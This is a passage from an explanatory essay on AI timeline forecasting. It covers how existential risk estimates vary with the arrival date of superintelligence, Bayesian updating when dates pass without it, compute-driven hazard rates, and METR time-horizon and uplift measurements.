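Each value is the chance of reaching a nearly ideal future. The researchers multiplied the chances that power stays reasonably spread out, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values have influence, and that these people neither lock in their mistakes nor fail to cooperate. For 2045, the first researcher's four factors multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, but 2035 is still the best of the three dates by a wide margin. On the published figures, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, and 55–90% more than in the 2045 world. The 2027 world does worse mainly because a few people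 are more likely to seize power in a fast takeoff, and the 2045 world does worse mainly because authoritarian governments are more likely to be in charge.

None of these figures can be used as conditional-risk estimates in a forecast, because a future could fall well short of ideal without any catastrophe. Forethought also warns that the same researchers might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

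One of the four factors, the concentration of power among a few people, overlaps with catastrophe on some definitions. The first researcher estimates that, if no AI takes over, the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost all the world's resources is 24% in the 2027 world, 20% in the 2035 world and 25% in the 2045 world. The second researcher's estimates are about 20%, 13.5% and 20%. Someone who counts this outcome as the permanent disempowerment of humanity would add it to the takeover risk. Their total risk would then fall less between 2035 and 2045 than the takeover risk alone, and could rise.

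### What polls show about the slope

In a 2022 forum thread, Lifland asked readers how the risk depends on the arrival date, and their individual answers make it possible to calculate a median for each period.

| Arrival of AGI | Median risk of existential catastrophe | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 87% | 40 |
| 2025–2029 | 74.5% | 42 |
| 2030–2039 | 65% | 43 |
| 2040–2059 | 46% | 41 |
| 2060 or later | 34% | 42 |

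Two people seem to have answered from two accounts each, but leaving out the duplicates changes no median by more than three points. The decline also appears within individual forecasts. Of the 43 people who gave a figure for more than one period, 41 gave a lower risk for their latest period than for their earliest.

These readers thought the risk fell more steeply with later arrival than Lifland did, but combining their medians with his arrival probabilities gives nearly the same total, 49.5% against his 50.45%. Removing the years before 2030 lowers their total by 2.6 points and his by one point. Forecasters with almost the same P(doom) can therefore change their estimates by different amounts after the same news about timelines.

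The thread is weak evidence about how the risk actually changes with superintelligence's arrival date. The respondents chose to take part, mostly came from communities already worried about AI, and answered before ChatGPT existed. They may also have relied on the same few arguments.

A survey from February 2026 is more recent, but its question about risk is less useful here. Before that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent wrote that most of their estimate came from indirect effects of technology such as nuclear war. The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Their median year for a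 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033.

Respondents who gave earlier dates for AGI tended to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between the AGI year and the risk was −0.25, so differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.01, so the correlation is hard to distinguish from zero.

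Even a strong correlation across people between earlier AGI forecasts and higher risk estimates would not show how any one person's risk estimate depends on the arrival date. One respondent might expect AGI in 2029 and put the risk at 60% whenever it comes, while another expects it in 2045 and puts the risk at 10% whenever it comes. The earlier date goes with the higher risk, but neither respondent thinks a delay would make AGI safer. They may disagree about how powerful AI is likely to become. Someone who thinks intelligence is easy to build, and easy to improve once built, has a reason to expect AGI both to arrive early and to be dangerous.

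The summit's guest list may also distort the correlation. People who expect AGI late and think it fairly safe have little reason to spend their careers on existential risk, so few of them will have attended. Attendees who expected AGI late probably had some other reason to worry, such as a high estimate of the risk. Their presence would make any link between early forecasts and high risk estimates look weaker than it is among AI experts in general.

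### Delays that people choose

Superintelligence might come five years later because it is hard to build, because investors lose interest, or because developers or governments decide to wait. The world would be better prepared after some of these delays than after others.

A delay caused by technical difficulty slows every developer at once, without anyone having to negotiate or check that rivals are complying. But no one is obliged to use the extra time for safety. Companies can keep their best people on making AI more capable, and politicians may conclude that the danger was exaggerated. A delay caused by a collapse in investment could be worse for preparation. Forethought expects safety organisations to be well funded in the 2027 world because their backers have made money from AI companies, and a crash would destroy some of that wealth. It might also bankrupt today's leading companies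 and let their successors buy chips cheaply.

Developers who choose to delay can plan how to use the time. When Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, it also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Developers can also choose when to pause. Bostrom argues that a pause is most valuable after a company can build AGI but before it deploys it widely. Safety researchers can then test the real system in confinement and use its abilities in their own work, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing which results will carry over. He expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, before it slows. In some of his scenarios, it is best to reach AGI sooner than planned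 and use some of the time saved to pause before wide deployment.

A deliberate delay can last only until rivals catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replies that reducing the risk to a very small level would take many years. If Lifland is right, no American lead is long enough, and a sufficient delay would probably need an agreement with China.

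Smaller measures delay superintelligence by less than their supporters hope. Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted postponed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

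Several proposals from 2026 would go much further. The AI Futures Project wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. The same month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world does not yet have the tools for a deliberate slowdown and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances until they can proceed safely. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

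A pause that ends only when safety has improved would make later superintelligence safer almost by design, if the people in charge can judge safety correctly and everyone complies. Bostrom lists ways a pause could instead make matters worse. Developers might move to less scrupulous countries, military projects might be exempt, signatories might cheat, and chips might accumulate during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. A pause might also come so early that it seems pointless, making people less willing to pause again when it matters.

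Forecasters therefore need to know which kind of delay a timeline allows for. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments enforced a pause and 2027 passed without such an AI, that would not show that the forecast was wrong about the technology.

The cause of a delay can change the overall risk as much as the delay itself. Suppose Forecaster A again moves the 30% chance of arrival before 2030 into the 2030s. With A's usual conditional risk of 35% for that decade, the overall risk by 2100 falls from 32.25% to 27.75%. If the delay were a well-run pause, A might put the risk for the postponed arrivals at 25%, for a total of 24.75%. If it followed an investment crash that had emptied the safety teams and left a large stock of cheap chips, A might put that risk at 45%, for a total of 30.75%.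 These two totals differ by six percentage points with the same arrival dates, which is more than the 4.5-point reduction from changing the dates alone.

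## What follows when a date passes without superintelligence

Suppose 2030 begins without superintelligence, and Forecaster A has learned nothing else about how fast AI improved or why it fell short. Forecaster A must then scale up the probabilities of all the remaining possibilities by the same factor. The years before 2030 would have passed without superintelligence whether it was going to arrive in 2031, in 2080 or never, so their passing doesn't change the relative odds of these possibilities.

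### A letter in a desk

People find this kind of updating hard. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) tested it in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* with a puzzle about a missing letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any drawer. Someone searches the drawers one by one and doesn't find it in the first few. How likely is it now that the letter is in the next drawer, and how likely is it to be in the desk at all?

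Each drawer starts with a 10% chance, so the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere can be treated as two more drawers that the searcher can't open. After four empty drawers, six equally likely places remain, and four of them are in the desk. The next drawer therefore has a one in six chance of holding the letter, and the desk as a whole has a four in six chance.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance for the next drawer | Chance for the whole desk |
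|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In general, if the desk has n drawers and a starting chance L of holding the letter, then after i empty drawers the chance that the letter is in the next drawer is L / (n − iL). The chance that it is anywhere in the desk is n − i times as large. Falk and colleagues call these chances the short-term and long-term hope functions. As the search goes on, short-term hope rises and long-term hope falls.

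They gave 61 students the desk puzzle and an equivalent one about waiting for a late-night bus that may have stopped running. Each student answered one question about short-term hope and one about long-term hope. Only 12 correctly identified the direction in which each kind of hope changes, and nobody who had to give numbers got them all right. About two-thirds of the answers relied on holding constant a probability that should have changed. Some students kept the desk's probability at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others kept each unopened drawer at 10%, so the desk's probability fell ten points with each empty drawer.

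Falk and colleagues think the students treated the probability as a property of the desk, like its size, when it describes what the searcher knows. Some had also learned that earlier coin tosses don't affect later ones, and misapplied that lesson. Drawing the two locked drawers helped, and a third of a new group of 54 students then solved the desk puzzle, but none of them solved the bus puzzle that came straight after it.

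Waiting for superintelligence is more like the bus puzzle, and it is easy to adjust a forecast too little or too much. Forecaster A started with a 90% chance of arrival this century, including 30% before 2030. If 2030 comes without superintelligence and A still says 90%, A has ignored the years without an arrival. If A subtracts the 30 points and says 60%, A has counted those years too heavily. The correct figure is 60/70, or 85.7%, because 70 points of the original probability remain possible and 60 of them are for arrival later this century.

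The same scaling raises the chance that superintelligence arrives in the 2030s to 50% and the chance that it doesn't arrive this century to 14.3%. Both can rise at once, as Falk and colleagues illustrate with police searching a neighbourhood for an escaped prisoner. The police are right to grow more alert at each new door, even though every empty house makes it less likely that the prisoner is in the neighbourhood at all.

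Forecaster A's probability of superintelligence arriving in the 2030s rises, but A's probability of it arriving within the next ten years falls, from about 56% at the start of 2027 to 50% at the start of 2030. The earlier ten-year period included the whole 30% chance of arrival before 2030. A's median moves from the end of 2034 to the end of 2039, so it was eight years away at the start of 2027 and is ten years away at the start of 2030. Forecaster B's median becomes only about six months later.

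### Why narrow forecasts fail late and suddenly

If a forecast puts most of its probability on a few years, the chance that AI ever arrives should fall only slightly before those years and sharply once they have passed without it. Suppose two people in 2000 both thought there was a 90% chance that someone would eventually build human-level AI. One spread the 90% evenly over the years from 2000 to 2100. The other used a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, which put about 95% of that probability between 2030 and 2070. The table gives the probability each should assign to AI ever arriving if it still hasn't by a given year.

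| No AI by | Even spread | Bell curve around 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| 2050 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 2070 | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| 2080 | 64.3% | 1.2% |
| 2090 | 47.4% | 0.03% |

For the first 30 years, the bell curve looks like the safer forecast, because only 2% of its probability falls in those years. By 2070, 98% of it has passed, leaving about two of the original 90 points against the ten points for "never", which have not changed. The even spread loses the same number of points every year, so confidence that superintelligence will arrive declines slowly for decades and collapses only near the end of the century.

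The drop to 17% depends on the forecaster considering only two possibilities, the narrow curve and "never". Suppose the forecaster had instead put 80% on the curve, 10% on arrival after 2100 and 10% on "never". In 2070, the chance that AI will ever arrive would then be 54%, so a small allowance for being wrong about the dates makes a big difference once the favoured dates have passed. A forecaster who gives "never" a probability of zero will keep it at zero however long they wait. Falk and colleagues mention Sherlock Holmes, who is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so each empty bust he smashes makes him surer that the next one contains it.

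Most published forecasts are broad enough to avoid a collapse like this, but readers may not notice how broad they are. Ord warns in his Forethought essay that when a named year passes without superintelligence, people may dismiss everyone who mentioned it. He expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets treated the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. If superintelligence does not arrive during the current US presidential term, the 28% probability Kokotajlo gave to that period will fall to zero. His other probabilities should then grow by a factor of about 1.4, which would change his forecast but hardly refute it.

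### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the probability that superintelligence arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before. A forecaster calculates it by dividing the probability assigned to that year by the probability remaining at the start of the year. Suppose A's 30% is spread evenly over 2027, 2028 and 2029. The hazard rate is 10% in 2027, 10/90 or 11.1% in 2028, and 10/80 or 12.5% in 2029. It then falls to 5.7% in 2030, because A put only four points on each of the next five years.

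The implications of a year without superintelligence depend on whether the hazard rate is constant, rising or falling. The three forecasters in the next table all give superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in the first year. One keeps the rate at 10%, one raises it by two percentage points a year, and one lowers it by a fifth each year.

| Hazard rate | Next five years, at the start | Next year, after three failed years | Next five years, after three failed years |
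|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 41% | 10% | 41% |
| Rising | 53% | 16% | 67% |
| Falling | 29% | 5% | 16% |

With a constant hazard rate of about 10% a year, three years without superintelligence leave the outlook unchanged, and the median arrival date is still about six and a half years away. This model would suit a technology that depends on one lucky discovery that could come at any time.

A rising rate makes sense if superintelligence requires a certain amount of computing power, nobody knows exactly how much, and developers are approaching the likely range. Each year without superintelligence then brings them closer to the required amount, so forecasters should become more alert as time passes, as they would with the drawers.

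The chance of developing superintelligence in a given year could fall over time, because researchers tried the most promising ideas first or because the money and chips behind their work are growing more slowly. In that case, the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, the less likely it is to arrive in the following year.

A forecaster's estimate also falls when the rate is uncertain. Falk and colleagues describe an absent-minded professor who is searching her desk for a letter and forgets which drawers she has searched. If the letter is in the desk, each attempt has a one in eight chance of finding it. After seven failures, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 61%, and the chance that her next attempt succeeds has fallen from 10% to 7.6%. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a constant yearly chance of arriving, but isn't sure that chance is above zero, should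 likewise lower the estimate after every year without it.

### Learning from 70 years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked out a rule for how much the estimate should fall. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched AI as a research field. Each year this person heard how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI, but nothing about what the systems could do.

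The traditional starting point is a rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After n failures, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the rule gave AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson rejected this result because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is too high for a very ambitious research project.

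His own rule lets the forecaster choose the starting chance:

chance in the next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance in the first year, n is the number of failed years, and v sets how much weight the starting chance keeps as failures accumulate. When v is 1, the chance halves after N failed years. Davidson chose N by comparing AGI with other cases, such as ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields had set out to build. He considered values from 100 to 1,000 reasonable and used 300 as his central value.

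With N at 300 and v at 1, the yearly chance of AGI falls from 1 in 300 in the first year to 1 in 364 after 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. Three more failed years, from 2027 to 2029, would lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 370 to 1 in 373. A few more years without AGI barely change the forecast of someone who expected a long wait from the start. Davidson concluded that the fact that AGI had not yet been built was not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036. A forecaster could get much below 5% only by assuming from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

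But calendar years are a poor measure of how hard people have tried to build AGI. In another version of the rule, each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. A recent year then contains far more trials than a year in the 1960s, and Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 15%. A year without AGI is also stronger evidence if computing power grew quickly that year. He combined several versions, gave 10% initial weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance by 2036.

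That figure is now far below most forecasts because the rule deliberately ignores how close AI has come to AGI. In 2021, Davidson thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, since the systems of the time were much less capable than AGI. AI has since solved important open problems in mathematics, so the omitted evidence now suggests that AGI will arrive earlier than the rule implies. Davidson intended the rule only as a starting point that people would adjust using such evidence. A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the report, objects that the rule is useless even as a starting point, because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate.

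Davidson also tested models in which researchers have to complete several steps in sequence. The yearly chance of success is tiny in the early decades, rises to a peak, and then slowly declines. After a few decades, these models agreed with his simpler rule to within a factor of two, because they assumed no knowledge of how many steps remained.

### The argument for a peak around 2028–2032

Some forecasters think the hazard rate for AGI, the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, is now approaching a peak. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast implies a peak in the next presidential term. He gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to all later dates. Dividing each term's probability by the probability left at its start, then converting to annual rates, gives a hazard of about 11% a year until January 2029, 15% a year in the next term,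 and 10% a year in the term after.

The main argument for a peak is that AI is most likely to reach AGI while the computing power and labour behind it are growing fastest. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes this argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026. The total computing power available for AI now triples each year. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours explained on the organisation's podcast in January 2026 that the industry has managed this partly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses. By 2032 it would already have a huge share of all three, with little left to take.

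Chips may run short first. AI already uses about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips. After one more doubling, further growth would require new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML can supply. 80,000 Hours thinks these machines might allow chip production to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If the chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year instead of 200%.

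Electricity and people could also become scarce. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a tenfold increase in sales would require at least 40%. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and the whole field can't keep growing that fast for long. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in computing power and in the number of researchers both slowed dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

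Bigger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one or two years to build and a new chip factory four or five. Investors will probably want a return on one stage before they pay for the next. Epoch AI calculated that these delays would postpone the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

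A slowdown in inputs lowers the hazard rate even if AGI gets no harder to reach. Suppose every tripling of computing power has a 10% chance of producing AGI. If computing power triples each year, the hazard rate is 10% a year. If growth slows to 50% a year, a tripling takes 2.7 years and the hazard rate drops to 3.8%. The median wait rises from less than seven years to almost 18.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made a related calculation for time horizons. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they estimated that AI would succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They checked the theory against two families of models and it fitted fairly well, though they did not consider the check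 decisive. Time horizons have since grown faster than the trend used in the paper, so its dates are probably too late, but this faster growth doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped keeping up.

### If the window closes

If the window passes without AGI, Wiblin thinks it would almost certainly still arrive after a "slower grind" of building factories and improving chips. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, very roughly gives 40% to a fast scenario in which AI transforms the world within the next few years, 30% to a slower one in which it does so before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the fast scenario doesn't happen and the other two remain equally likely, each rises to 50%.

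A forecaster who does this should not then lower the probabilities for the 2030s again to account for the slowdown. Todd already expected it when he chose his percentages, and so did Kokotajlo when he gave only 13% to the presidential term that begins in 2033. A forecaster who had assumed a constant hazard rate, however, would have to lower the probabilities for later years. Either way, the date would still be hard to predict. The AI Futures Project says that if its timelines turn out longer, it may become less certain about the date, partly because slower growth in computing power and labour spreads the possible dates over more years.

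One objection to this argument is that AI itself might remove the limits. If AI can do the work of researchers, the shortage of people would matter much less, and better software could make up for slower growth in chips. Money might not run out either. 80,000 Hours reports that revenue at the leading AI companies has been growing 5.5-fold a year in 2026, and at that rate it would reach about $10 trillion in two and a half years. Companies earning that much could pay far more for electricity and finance many new chip factories. Whitfill and colleagues rule out part of this objection by assuming in their model that computing power, not research labour, limits the discovery of better methods.

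Much therefore depends on whether AI takes over AI research before growth in the inputs slows. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) put nearly complete automation at the far end of the window. The November forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027, would put it before the expected slowdown. On those dates, the hazard rate may keep rising when the argument about inputs implies it should fall.

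Automated researchers would still need chips for experiments, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, such limits on parallel work could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated research. Davidson argues in a 2026 article for Forethought that data shortages will slow such an acceleration but not prevent it.

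If AGI has not arrived by 2033, a forecaster will need to know more than the date to estimate the hazard rate. The rate has probably peaked if people still do most of the research and computing power is growing by 50% a year. But if AI does most of the research and progress is still accelerating, the peak may lie ahead, and lowering the rate because of the date alone would be a mistake.

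## What slower progress says about later dates

If superintelligence is coming before 2030, AI should already be improving quickly, so a year of slow progress makes arrival by then less likely. The size of the drop in probability depends on how much more likely a slow year would be if superintelligence were further off.

### A slow year and a fast year

Suppose Forecaster A decides in advance what will count as slow, for example a year in which AI time horizons take more than five months to double. A thinks such a year has a 30% chance if superintelligence will arrive before 2030 and an 80% chance otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 30 to 80. If the year is slow, A multiplies the starting probability of each case by the chance of a slow year in that case, then divides each result by the sum of the two.

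| Arrival | Starting probability | Chance of a slow year | Product | After a slow year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 30% | 9% | 13.8% |
| Later or not this century | 70% | 80% | 56% | 86.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 65% | 100% |

A therefore gave a slow year a 65% probability and a fast year 35%. A fast year would have raised the probability of arrival before 2030 to 21/35, or 60%. If the risk stays at 50% given arrival before 2030 and at an average of 24.6% otherwise, the overall risk by 2100 falls from 32.25% to 28.2% after a slow year and rises to 39.9% after a fast one.

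A's two possible estimates after the year, weighted by their probabilities, average to the starting estimate. For early arrival, 65% × 13.8% plus 35% × 60% is 30%, and the same calculation for the overall risk gives 32.25%. The averages must match because A's original 30% for early arrival already combined 9 percentage points from cases where the year is slow and 21 from cases where it is fast. So anyone who expects their estimate to fall next year whatever happens should lower it now.

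The rule also explains why a slow year changes A's estimate of the risk less than a fast year would. A thought a slow year nearly twice as likely as a fast one, so a slow year lowers the estimate by 4.1 points, while a fast year would raise it by 7.6. A second slow year, if it were equally informative, would cut the chance of early arrival to 5.7% and the risk to 26.1%. Further slow years would bring the risk closer to 24.6%, A's estimate if 2030 comes without superintelligence. Reaching 2030 without it is the extreme case of this kind of evidence, because that rules out early arrival completely.

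A has assumed so far that a slow year is equally likely whether superintelligence arrives in the 2030s or later. But slow progress is probably less surprising if superintelligence is 50 years away than if it is eight years away. Suppose the chance of a slow year is 70% for arrival in the 2030s and 90% for anything later, which still averages 80%. The chance of arrival before 2030 again falls by more than half, to 13.8%, but the chance of arrival in the 2030s rises only from 35% to 37.7%, instead of to 43.1%. The overall risk drops to 27.0%.

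### From a time horizon to a date

The example depends on having some way to measure pace, and forecasters mostly use the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

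chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. If b were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person one hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI can work alone. It also doesn't mean that the AI can do everything a person does in that time. GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed knew little about each project beforehand, so their times are closer to a new contractor's than an experienced employee's.

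To extrapolate a date, a forecaster chooses a horizon H that seems long enough for the milestone, counts the doublings from the current horizon h, and multiplies by the doubling time d:

time remaining = d × log₂(H / h)

A horizon of two hours has to double 6.4 times to reach one work-month, or 167 hours. That takes 25.5 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 44.7 months if it doubles every seven. The next table gives the wait in months for other thresholds. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before.

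| Horizon needed | Doublings from two hours | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-week (40 hours) | 4.3 | 30.3 | 17.3 | 14.6 |
| One work-month (167 hours) | 6.4 | 44.7 | 25.5 | 19.6 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 10.0 | 69.8 | 39.9 | 26.0 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 11.6 | 80.9 | 46.2 | 28.2 |

New data often matter less than these choices. If a new model's horizon is 50% above the trend, AI is about 2.3 months ahead of schedule at a four-month doubling time. Raising the threshold from a work-month to a work-year adds more than 14 months, while assuming acceleration shortens the wait for a work-year horizon by almost 14 months. With acceleration, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so many forecasters expect the trend to bend upwards eventually,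 though they disagree about when.

Even the doubling time depends partly on the choice of period and tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, it would take 41, 27 and 19 months respectively to grow from two hours to a work-month. The figure since 2023 had been 165 days before METR changed its set of tasks, and METR thinks the new tasks simply have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

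### How precisely anyone can see a slowdown

A single model's result can rarely show whether progress was slow that year. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. It had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

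The trend across many models is steadier. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and for people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, that would shift an extrapolated date by almost five months. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

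The doubling time may also change because of the scale used to measure progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An AI improving steadily could move quickly through the first range and appear to slow down in the second.

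Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks nobody can say whether AI capability in general is growing exponentially or stalling, because no measure of it has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees of temperature do. This is a good objection to many claims about slowdowns, but it matters less for forecasts of when a particular measurement will reach a particular value. Those need only a stable trend and a meaningful threshold, though forecasters are least sure about the threshold. Cotra doubts that time horizons will remain meaningful beyond a few weeks, because most projects that take months break down into shorter tasks that different workers can do in parallel. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects, though she suspects that splitting up the work would itself be hard.

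Measurement error weakens A's evidence. Suppose A's test mislabels one in five slow years as fast and one in five fast years as slow. The chance that it labels a year slow is then 38% if arrival comes before 2030 and 68% otherwise. A slow label lowers the probability of early arrival to 19.3%, compared with 13.8% without error, and lowers the overall risk by 2.7 points instead of 4.1.

### How the AI Futures Model reaches a date

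A straight extrapolation assumes that whatever has driven the trend will keep growing at the same rate. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is an attempt to simulate those causes. It uses forecasts of the leading company's computing power and research staff, whose growth slows as chips, money and recruits run short. Researchers use some of the computing power for experiments, which lead to more efficient software. Multiplying software efficiency by the computing power used for training gives "effective compute", the model's measure of how much a company has put into its AI.

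The forecaster then estimates how much effective compute an AI would need to replace all of a company's programmers. In the original version, the forecaster chose the time horizon such an AI would have, usually at an 80% success rate, and used METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute would produce it. The simulation runs until the company reaches that amount. Along the way, AI takes over more of the coding, so experiments are quicker to write and software improves sooner. This feedback is limited because each improvement is harder to find than the last, and because faster coding helps little when experiments have to wait for chips. Repeating the simulation with different values for the uncertain inputs produces a spread of dates. Later stages of the model cover "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and then AI improving itself.

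METR counts 33 parameters in the model. One of them sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and changing it alone could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that replacing his accelerating trend with a constant doubling time moved his date five years later. Using the recent doubling time of about four months then moved it four years earlier. The AI Futures Project reported that in spring 2026 he cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new AI model had impressed him. At a constant four-month doubling time, that change moves the date about six months earlier, a larger shift than most new measurements cause.

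In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of setting the required effective compute because of these weaknesses. They prefer the one based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In a simplified version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a constant rate. With Kokotajlo's median values, uplift is now 2, the excess doubles every five months, and coding is fully automated when uplift reaches 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be fully automated in May 2028.

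The threshold matters much less for uplift than for time horizons. If full automation needed an uplift of 32, the median in the full model, the date would move by only three and a half months. Kokotajlo had wondered whether a time horizon of one month would be enough or whether one of 100 years would be needed, and those two thresholds are 41 months apart at a four-month doubling time.

But the current uplift is harder to estimate. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which it considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4. In the simple model, uplift takes 33 months to reach 20 if it starts at 1.2, but 13 months if it starts at 4. Better experiments could narrow this gap. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight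 hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either an older or a newer AI model, assigned at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one achieved in eight. That is a speed-up of 1.8, but only relative to the older model and on one task.

The other addition is revenue, which shows whether customers find AI useful outside tests. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Nobody knows what revenue would correspond to full automation, and earlier technology booms all levelled off. Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. However, the methods differ only in how they set the amount of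 effective compute needed, so an error elsewhere in the model would affect all three.

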